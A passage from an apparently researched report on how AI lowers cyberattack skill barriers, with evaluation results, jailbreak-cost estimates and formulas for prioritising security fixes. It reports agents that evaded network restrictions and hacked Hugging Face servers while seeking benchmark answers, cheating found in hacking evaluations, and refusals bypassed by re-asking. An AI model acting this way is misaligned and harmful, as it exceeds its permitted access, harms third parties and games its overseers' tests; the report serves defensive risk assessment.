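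The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more, and less if each machine is worth more or the exploit reaches more new machines. Suppose the exploit costs as much as 1,000 infected machines would bring in, reaches no new machines, and the attacker discounts at 1% a day. The wait is 100 × ln(1,000), or 691 days. If the cost falls to a tenth of that, the wait drops to 461 days, and if it falls to a hundredth, the wait drops to 230 days. As the cost approaches zero, the model matches the older assumption that attackers will use any flaw available to them.

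The work-averse attacker model predicts that attackers will mostly reuse the same exploit and seldom build a second one for the same version of the same software. Allodi and colleagues tested this on more than two million records of paired attacks on Symantec's customers, from data collected in 2013. The predictions largely held, although the results for server software were mixed. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. In an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) estimated that a new exploit replaced an old one after about two years.

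In one exception to the model's predictions, attackers used two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The published exploit code for the two was nearly identical, with parts rearranged and variables renamed, so the additional exploit had taken almost no extra work. Anything that makes exploits in general easy to produce, including AI, could make such cases common.

The statistical model explains only around 10% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern, even if attackers weren't reluctant to work. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they can't rule it out. Either way, cheaper exploit writing would increase the number of flaws that attackers use.

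Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides a more recent test. In April 2026, it gave a group of large US companies early access to an AI model that finds vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with other large firms outside China. The number of the participants' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with their disclosures, but the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. This would be expected if attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws, though the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise in exploitation.

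The model covers mass attackers, who want many ordinary machines, but not groups that pursue a few valuable targets. It gives a developer some reason to think that most criminals will ignore S while flaws like K are plentiful. It is much less reassuring about W, because only a few companies hold valuable model weights and the attackers who want them are likely to be the kind the model excludes.

### How many flaws attackers ever use

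*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities and found that 4.1% had public exploit code within a year. The median wait for that code was two days, but a small share came so late that the mean was 91. Mosk found similar rates for flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, from 2.3% to 4.8% depending on the group of vendors.

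Other recent figures are several times higher. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities from 2025, about a fifth of that year's total, and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found public or functional exploit code for 19% of the vulnerabilities it collected in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck attributes much of the recent growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. Code that doesn't work doesn't reduce the skill an attack needs, so these figures probably overstate how many attacks have become easier.

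Public exploit code is also an unreliable sign of actual attacks. Many flaws with public code are never attacked, and attackers often write their own code and keep it private. According to VulnCheck, about a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

The share of flaws that attackers have used ranges from under 1% to about 15%, depending on what the researchers count:

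- Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, cites studies that put it at about 15% and falling. They looked at popular products such as Windows and Adobe Reader, which attract more attacks than most software.
- Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* gives about 6%, or 13,807 flaws, for all published vulnerabilities with any recorded exploitation activity up to mid-2024.
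- Mosk finds 1.4% to 2.4% for flaws published from January 2024 to March 2026, using catalogs of confirmed attacks up to October 2026.
- Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives 0.8% for 2025, counting only newly disclosed flaws with CVSS scores of 7 or more.

Even the direction of the trend depends on how the rate is defined. Rapid7's rate rose from less than 0.1% in 2022, while *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a fall from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Garrity divides all flaws newly added to VulnCheck's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, including old ones, by all flaws published in the same period. In the first half of 2026, additions grew by 10% and publications by 45%, so the ratio fell even though attacks did not decline.

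The share of flaws known to be exploited also depends on how long they are tracked. Among flaws in Chinese companies' products, Mosk finds that attackers had exploited 0.6% within 90 days of publication but 1.6% by October 2026. Many of these were in routers and cameras, where evidence of attacks took a median of 175 days to appear. A developer comparing this year's flaws with last year's should therefore track both for the same number of days after publication.

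Most of these counts include a flaw after a single confirmed attack, which is far from common use. Cyentia found that half of exploited vulnerabilities never show up in more than 0.02% of organizations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one organization in ten. Combined with the 6% figure, this means that fewer than 3 in every 1,000 published flaws spread that widely. Attacks on previously unknown flaws are just as uneven. Of the 20 such flaws Allodi describes, two led to millions of attacks, one led to twenty thousand, and nearly all the others led to only a few dozen each.

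### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

Reports that the time to exploitation has collapsed use different measures. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the latest average from Google's security researchers, who time the first attack relative to the release of a patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the starting point of that series. Zero Day Clock, a tracking site, groups flaws by year and measures from disclosure to exploitation. Garrity measures from publication to the first evidence of an attack, and Rapid7 from publication to a listing in CISA's KEV catalog.

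| Source | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security and Kutscher | Mean, from patch | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Median, from disclosure | 771 days (2018) | 0.5 days (2024) |
| Garrity | Median, from publication | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median, to KEV listing | 8.5 days (2024) | 5.0 days (2025) |

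The negative number means that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Attackers who exploit a flaw before the patch usually have to find it themselves or buy it from someone who did. The figure is therefore a better measure of how early experts act than of how soon everyone else can follow.

The fall in Zero Day Clock's median from two years to half a day is partly due to its method. Late attacks can raise a year's median, and flaws from 2018 have had many more years to be attacked than flaws from 2024. Late attacks are common. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 flaws newly recorded as exploited, or 30%, were more than a year old, and 55 of those were more than four years old. The median for 2024 will rise as attackers exploit more of that year's flaws.

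Garrity's measure avoids this problem because it groups flaws by when the evidence of attacks appeared. But a surge of new flaws makes the exploited ones younger on average, even if attackers work no faster. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with Garrity's counts for 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) shows that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. It then fell back to 23.4%. Attackers have probably become faster since 2018, but the evidence that they sped up sharply in 2026 is weak.

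The underlying dates are also less reliable than they look. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced each date to its source record and found that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first attempt were the dates when someone had published exploit code. A data-collection program had mislabeled them. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Most of the remaining dates record when a catalog listed a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. CISA, for example, listed 287 flaws on the day it launched KEV. Excluding such batches, the median time from disclosure to the first evidence of exploitation was 298 days, far longer than half a day.

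Publishing exploit code seems to speed up attacks. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that exploitation starts an average of 98 days earlier when code comes out before the patch. Some of that gap may exist because researchers write code for the flaws that attackers also find most attractive. Organizations also fixed these flaws about 10 days more slowly than other flaws.

### The trouble with famous cases

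Four of the six stories above end with an attack that anyone could carry out, but that fraction can't be applied to difficult attacks in general, because people remember WEP and WannaCry for how many attackers used them. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 difficult attacks and 20 become common. If 15 of those 20 become famous, along with 10 of the 980 that stay rare, then 60% of the famous attacks became common, compared with 2% of all the published attacks.

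Rowhammer and Spectre only partly correct for the bias toward famous attacks, because they are famous too. They became famous because the research was striking and the attacks affected a huge number of chips. Most other attacks that stayed rare are described in conference papers that few people outside the field have read.

The base rates, by contrast, cover every published flaw, including thousands in website plugins that few people use. Many of those flaws were never difficult to exploit, so the rates don't show how often a difficult attack on a valuable target becomes easy. The average for all flaws may be too low for W, because an attacker has more reason to invest in stealing a leading developer's model than in breaking into an obscure plugin. It may also be too high, because W requires access that few attackers have.

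Catalogs of exploited flaws cover some products better than others. CISA focuses on US government networks, and Mosk finds that its catalog lists 72% of the known exploited flaws in the Glasswing companies' products but only 6% of those in Chinese products. Jailbreaks usually don't appear in such catalogs, so a developer can't look up a base rate for J and has to ask whether it could become common in any of the ways earlier attacks did. Publication is the most obvious way, since J is only text and needs no special hardware.

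## How far AI has lowered the cost of attack

In the past, difficult attacks became common after somebody published, packaged or leaked them. AI can also make them common by supplying missing expertise on demand. But a model that can carry out an attack in a test doesn't necessarily let a beginner do the same, and even if it does, that doesn't show that criminals are using it this way. There is plenty of evidence about what models can do, but much less about how much they help beginners, and the evidence of real misuse is mostly individual cases.

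### What models can do alone

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack without human help. It measures each task by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives that length as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for the best models, compared with its estimate of every 8 months three months earlier.

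At the faster rate, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared that month, did far better. Of AISI's six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. The projection starts somewhat low because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model of its day at hacking, but that can't explain such a large gap.

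The tests are now too easy to show where the newest models begin to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which lowers the scores. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task on every attempt. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so some successes may be due more to shortcuts than to skill.

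Longer tests use simulated company networks. One, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The model starts inside these networks, and nobody defends them. An attacker whose agent succeeds 30% of the time would need a little over three attempts on average, which is hardly an obstacle if failed attempts have no consequences. On a defended network, however, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm.

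### AI agents against professional hackers

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend up to ten hours looking for flaws in a real network of about 8,000 machines at a large university. They gave AI agents the same job. In the better of its two configurations, their own agent scaffold, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and came second overall, outscoring nine of the ten professionals.

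The paper's abstract compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with professionals at $60, but the configuration that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version outscored five of the ten professionals. In late 2025, an attacker could therefore get average professional performance for much less than a professional's rate, or nearly the best performance for about the same rate.

Lin and colleagues scored the findings on their own scale of how hard a flaw is to exploit. The scale covers the attacker's skill, which CVSS mostly leaves out.

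| Score | What the attack takes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Using a documented feature as intended |
| 2 | An automated scanner and minimal extra work |
| 3 | Simple manual work with techniques from a web search |
| 4 | Public hacking tools or exploit code, or harder manual work |
| 6 | A simple custom exploit, or a chain with one other flaw |
| 8 | A complex custom exploit, or a chain of several flaws |
| 10 | The resources of a nation state |

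Scores of 5, 7 and 9 are for attacks that need more manual work than those scored one point lower. In the example queue, K would score about 3 or 4 because its one-line exploit is public. S would score about 8 if each of its three steps uses a separate flaw. W might start at 8 and drop to 4 once someone publishes code that works on the developer's hardware. A developer could record that drop before any attack takes place. The scores only rank attacks by difficulty, so an 8 isn't necessarily twice as hard as a 4.

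The scale separately rates how hard a flaw is to find, and ARTEMIS struggled with finding flaws. It missed some that the professionals found. When the researchers gave it hints about four of them, it found each one with at least one level of hint. They concluded that it had more trouble recognizing flaws than exploiting them. A leaked vulnerability report is therefore more dangerous for a developer, because it contains the hint an agent needs.

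University staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. Most professional tests also last one to two weeks rather than ten hours. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces. It ran on models from 2025, though, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Attack and repair on unpublished flaws

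A model may do well on a published flaw because its training data included the solution. To avoid this, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix. Seven combinations of model and scaffold had up to three hours to write an exploit and, in a separate task, up to three hours to write a repair. Each attempt received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

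| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Agents scored higher on repair than on exploitation in two environments and lower in three, including two where no agent earned any credit for a repair. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI agent will repair a flaw just because a similar agent can exploit it. The results don't prove that AI favors attackers, because the criteria for a good exploit and a good repair differ, and the researchers chose software they already knew well.

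The same researchers also tested models on 209 published memory flaws. GPT-5.5 triggered 201 of them and repaired 178. These scores are much higher than those for unpublished flaws, but the tasks were different. For instance, agents received crash reports for the published flaws and only had to reproduce the fault.

Some of the agent's repairs stopped only the known exploit. After a change blocked the original exploit, another one worked in 92 of 524 tests (18%). Some of these tests were on unfinished repairs, so the rate for final patches may be lower. A developer who uses AI to clear a backlog should still attack each patch again before closing the finding, because the ranking rule counts only attacks that the fix would stop.

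### Rare expertise at a price

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The attack cut the expected work to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and no deployed system used HAWK.

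The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. Most of the human help was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. Money had therefore replaced most of the expertise needed for the attack. A price of $100,000 would stop most amateurs but not a government or a successful ransomware gang. Access was still a barrier because Anthropic hadn't released the model to the public.

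The $100,000 is the cost of one successful attack. Spending the same amount on a new target might not produce an attack, so the expected cost of a break is higher if some searches fail. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, points out that the HAWK attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. That should worry a developer with a finding like S, which is difficult because combining the familiar steps takes work.

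Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The model took a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the method was correct. Attackers can often skip this work because running an exploit shows whether it works. The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key.

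### The cost of finding a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. In July 2026 the researchers, who work with the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester on each of four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five areas: cyberattacks and four types of weapon.

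| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Found with expert guidance (of 500) | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert guidance raised the success rate from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so skill still helps. But an attacker who has the search tool can do without that skill for $58 or $278.

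Building that tool is the harder part. The prices cover only the fees for using the models and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. For cyberattacks alone, the estimates are $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro if the attacker runs a quick check before fully testing a jailbreak, and $954 and about $6,200 without the check.

Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker using the same method on the two models that yielded nothing would probably have to spend at least $14,200 in any one area. Finding no successes in 1,000 random attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The estimate applies only to that method, and the test left out more elaborate attacks. AISI had announced an automated attack in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June,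 before Anthropic added its new classifier.

A developer can't infer uplift from these prices either, because the graders checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or gave an attacker anything unavailable elsewhere. For J, the useful comparison is between the weeks a specialist spent on it and the price of a jailbreak that gets similar help from another company's model.

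### What AI does for beginners

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organization. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial measured the effect of giving AI access to attackers with less than expert skill.

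The participants with AI did not do better by a statistically significant margin. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, add that people almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect, but the result makes a dramatic effect from the AI tools of 2025 unlikely, at least on these challenges.

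The same researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that plans and runs its own commands, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 lets many more people hack, including those without special expertise.

That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the trial's, because no beginners took part in the retest. The retest also used newer models and had the agent do more of the work, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. The beginners themselves may have limited the trial's results, because they had to know what to ask the chatbot and recognize when its answers were wrong. An agent can try a command, read the error and try again, so agents may have since removed that barrier.

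In a hacking contest, the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot from AI, but less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Biology offers another reason not to infer how well people will perform with a model from the model's own test scores. Models do well on written biology tests, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial of 153 novices in which 5.2% of those with AI completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The comparison with hacking is limited, because an agent can run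 commands for a beginner but can't do physical lab work.

### How long the strongest models stay exclusive

The strongest models may not stay limited to a few trusted organizations for long. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI found GPT-5.5 close behind later that month.

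Open-weight models take longer to catch up, but they matter more to attackers because their developers can't monitor users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025.

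CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability. That is a lag of about six months, which fits AISI's range, although CAISI's comparison covers more than hacking.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $0.28. Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

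If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat such a large jump. In July, AISI and CAISI found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading US models at hacking. Heldt and colleagues found a smaller gap on their unpublished flaws, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 averaged an attack score of 0.59 and Anthropic's Opus 5 averaged 0.60. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.13 on the same flaws, so this small set of tasks is a poor guide to how models rank in general.

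Four to seven months is about as long as a major repair takes. A developer who starts a six-month fix for W on the day a closed model first shows the necessary skill might not finish until that skill is available to anyone with enough computing power.

### Reports of real misuse

In 2025 Anthropic banned a user with limited coding ability who was using Claude to develop malware. The RAND trial tested for this kind of uplift and didn't clearly find it. This one case shows that such uplift can happen, but not how often, or whether the user could have developed the malware with other tools.

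Later that year Anthropic disrupted what it described as the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group that had used Claude to target about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers were already skilled, and Claude mainly saved them labor by doing most of the hands-on work.

AI agents have also broken into real systems without a criminal directing them. Heldt and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, were looking for answers to a benchmark. They exploited previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions, then compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AISI has disclosed a similar incident in one of its own hacking tests, in which agents took sustained action against real people and organizations.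 These incidents partly counter the objection that models have only succeeded on artificial networks.

Even so, the number of flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication hardly changed in the first half of 2026. Attackers may be using AI to reach more victims through the same flaws, which wouldn't change that number. Reports from AI companies are also incomplete, because a company can see what people do with its hosted models but not what they do with open-weight models on their own machines.

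### From test scores to risk estimates

A test score doesn't tell a developer how many more attacks to expect. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to bridge that gap. Their project, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, models nine types of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

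Multiplying the first three gives a yearly attack rate, and dividing that by 12 gives *r* in the ranking rule. The fourth is *H*.

The researchers first estimate each quantity for attackers without AI, using past cases and reports on attackers. To estimate the chance of success, they break an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. Experts then estimate a range for how much each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

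Small increases in several quantities can multiply into a large increase in harm. Suppose 100 groups each make 12 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The annual harm is $12 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 7%, the annual harm more than doubles to $25.2 million, although none of the three quantities rises by more than 40%.

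In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated harm. All four quantities contributed, and AI didn't consistently help low-skilled attackers more than skilled ones. A developer should therefore consider that AI may raise the risk of a difficult attack even before beginners can carry it out.

The estimates rest heavily on judgment. Nine human experts assessed only one of the nine types of attack, and the researchers used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and attempts than about the chance of success. For the number of attackers and attempts, the simulated experts often predicted a smaller effect from AI than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

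The figures for "current" AI also describe the systems of 2025. The researchers made a second set of estimates for an AI that reliably solves every task in their benchmarks, and these show significantly more harm. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have since solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks. AISI's tests are different from the researchers' benchmarks, but the results suggest that the second set of estimates now fits current AI better.

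## Turning a falling skill barrier into a weight

The ranking rule multiplies today's attack rate by the time a flaw stays open, which works only if the rate doesn't change. If the skill barrier is falling, a developer needs to estimate how many attacks to expect over the whole delay. To do this, the developer splits the barrier into parts, decides which could disappear, and models how the attack rate would rise, then checks whether different guesses change the ranking. Inputs in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is given.

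### Dividing the barrier

European laboratories that certify smartcards already divide difficulty this way. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, the number of samples needed and the equipment. It scores each factor twice, once for "identification", which means working out the attack and demonstrating it, and once for "exploitation", which means repeating it on another device from a script.

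Suppose an expert needs more than a month, specialized equipment and closely held design information to develop an attack. ENISA's tables give this 5 points for time, 5 for expertise, 4 for knowledge and 3 for equipment, for a total of 17. Someone with moderate training can then repeat the attack in a few hours with the same equipment, which scores 3, 2, 0 and 4 on the same factors, for a total of 9. ENISA adds the two totals to get 26 because the complete attack includes both steps. But once somebody publishes the script, the next attacker only has to repeat the attack, which scores 9. A developer who ranks fixes should therefore keep the two totals separate. ENISA notes that its assumption that attackers fully share their methods is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep theirs to themselves.

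For attacks on AI systems, a slightly different list of parts is more useful.

| Part of the barrier | What publication does | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the recipe | Removes it | Can rediscover it, especially with a hint |
| Domain expertise | Removes much of it if working code comes too | Supplies more of it with each generation of models |
| Skill with AI models | Removes it if the prompt or agent can be copied | Reduces it as agents need less guidance |
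| Labor | Removes little without a tool | Removes much of it |
| Compute | Removes little | Lowers the cost of some attacks but adds model fees |
| Physical or insider access | Removes almost none | Removes little, apart from helping to deceive insiders |

Publishing an attack doesn't always remove the need for expertise. In ENISA's definitions, a "proficient" attacker can follow a detailed procedure, while an "expert" can invent one or adapt it to a new target. But ENISA allows an expert rating for a published procedure if it is very complex to carry out. Published code for a Rowhammer attack might qualify, since the bit flips an attacker can use differ from chip to chip.

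Compute is a weak barrier to many attacks that AI agents can carry out. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model made the least progress, so an attacker may need a more expensive one, but almost anyone can afford $85.

Access seems to be the most durable part, but attackers can sometimes buy it. W requires the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the model. If the developer rents GPUs from a cloud provider that shares them among customers, an attacker may be able to rent time on the same GPUs. If the developer owns the machines and runs only its own programs on them, the attacker has to break in first or recruit an employee.

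Some parts of an attack matter more than others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger from AI is a collapse in the resources needed for previously demanding stages of an attack. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drew up seven typical attack chains and looked for the bottleneck in each. They propose measuring how far AI reduces the time and expertise that each bottleneck requires, and how easily an attacker can repeat the step on other targets. An attack that needs a week of programming and a bribed employee won't become common just because a model can do the programming in an hour.

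The division also gives a ceiling on how much the attack rate could rise. Suppose 1 in 100 people with the motive and access for an attack has the expertise. If AI supplied that expertise to everyone, the rate could rise about a hundredfold before the other parts of the barrier limited it. The share has to be measured among people who already have access. Skilled groups are also better at getting access, so using the share among all attackers would exaggerate the increase.

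When an attacker can choose between routes, the easiest one determines the skill barrier. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) maps these choices for a healthcare assistant and compares defenses by how much harder they make the routes per unit of cost. But it scores difficulty with CVSS, so the comparison would stay the same if AI made one of the steps trivial.

### Two ways the attack rate can rise

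In the first model, the barrier declines gradually. Let *r* be today's attack rate and *D* the delay before the fix takes effect, which is the *T* of the ranking rule. Both are now in years rather than months. If the attack rate doubles every *d* years, the number of successful attacks to expect during the delay is

*r* × (2^(*D*/*d*) − 1) × *d* / ln 2

In the second model, the barrier collapses suddenly. Somebody publishes the recipe, or a new AI model can carry out the whole attack, and the rate jumps from *r* to a higher rate, *R*. Nobody knows when this will happen, but there is a constant hazard *h*, the rate per year at which such collapses occur. The number of attacks to expect is then

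*r* × *D* + (*R* − *r*) × [*D* − (1 − e^(−*hD*))/*h*]

The part in square brackets is the expected time that the flaw remains open after the collapse.

For the examples, *r* is 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years at today's rate. In the gradual model, the rate doubles every six months, so *d* is 0.5. In the sudden model, *R* is 2 attacks a year, and an *h* of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of a collapse within a year.

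| Delay | Constant rate | Gradual decline | Sudden collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| 12 months | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.44 |
| 24 months | 0.040 | 0.216 | 1.50 |

The developer can divide a result by the constant-rate figure to get a weight, then multiply the finding's priority by that weight. In the gradual model, the weight is 1.2 for a delay of three months, 2.2 for twelve months and 5.4 for twenty-four months. The weight depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. If the fix is due in less than half a doubling time, the developer can ignore the weight with an error of no more than about 20%.

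The sudden model needs more care because a three-month delay already has a weight of 7 but adds only 0.03 expected attacks, compared with 1.46 over two years. That increase hardly matters if an attack would do $10,000 of damage, but if it would do $100 million, the extra expected loss is about $3 million. For short delays, the extra attacks in both models grow at least roughly with the square of the delay, so halving the delay removes about three quarters of them.

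A team's average delay is therefore a poor guide to its risk. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that patching times are heavy-tailed, with some flaws staying open far longer than most. Suppose a team fixes nine difficult findings in one month each and leaves a tenth open for two years. The average delay is 3.3 months, which in the gradual model implies 0.07 expected attacks across the ten. Using each finding's actual delay instead gives 0.23, nearly all of it from the tenth.

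The gradual model fits when the main obstacles are labor and compute, which tend to get cheaper over time. The sudden model fits a secret recipe better, and may also fit expertise, because AI abilities can arrive abruptly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defenses than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so ordinary users may not get the same help. The attack rate would jump only when would-be attackers get such a model.

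Neither formula works for arbitrarily long delays. At the rates above, the gradual model would reach 2 attacks a year after about 3.3 years. If that is the ceiling, the rate should stay there instead of continuing to double. The formulas also assume that the developer keeps to its planned schedule after the first attack, but it would probably rush out a fix.

AI can also shorten the delay by helping developers write repairs. If it halves both the delay and the doubling time, the weight in the gradual model stays the same. But *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* shows that successful exploits can become more frequent even when AI speeds up attack and defense equally. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) likewise concludes that security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI makes patching so fast that finding flaws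 becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits then grows without bound.

### Lead time

So far, *D* has been the whole time until the fix takes effect. But if the repair takes six months, the flaw will stay open for those six months even if work starts today. Postponing the start by a year leaves the system exposed from month 6 to month 18 as well, when attacks are more likely than they are now. In the gradual example, the postponement adds 0.087 expected attacks, twice the 0.043 in the table. In the sudden example, it adds 0.79 instead of 0.44.

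A developer could instead watch for the skill barrier to collapse and start the repair then. The expected number of attacks during the repair is *R* times the length of the repair. If *R* is 2 attacks a year, that is 0.04 attacks for a one-week repair and 1 for a six-month repair, plus any attacks that happen before anyone notices the collapse.

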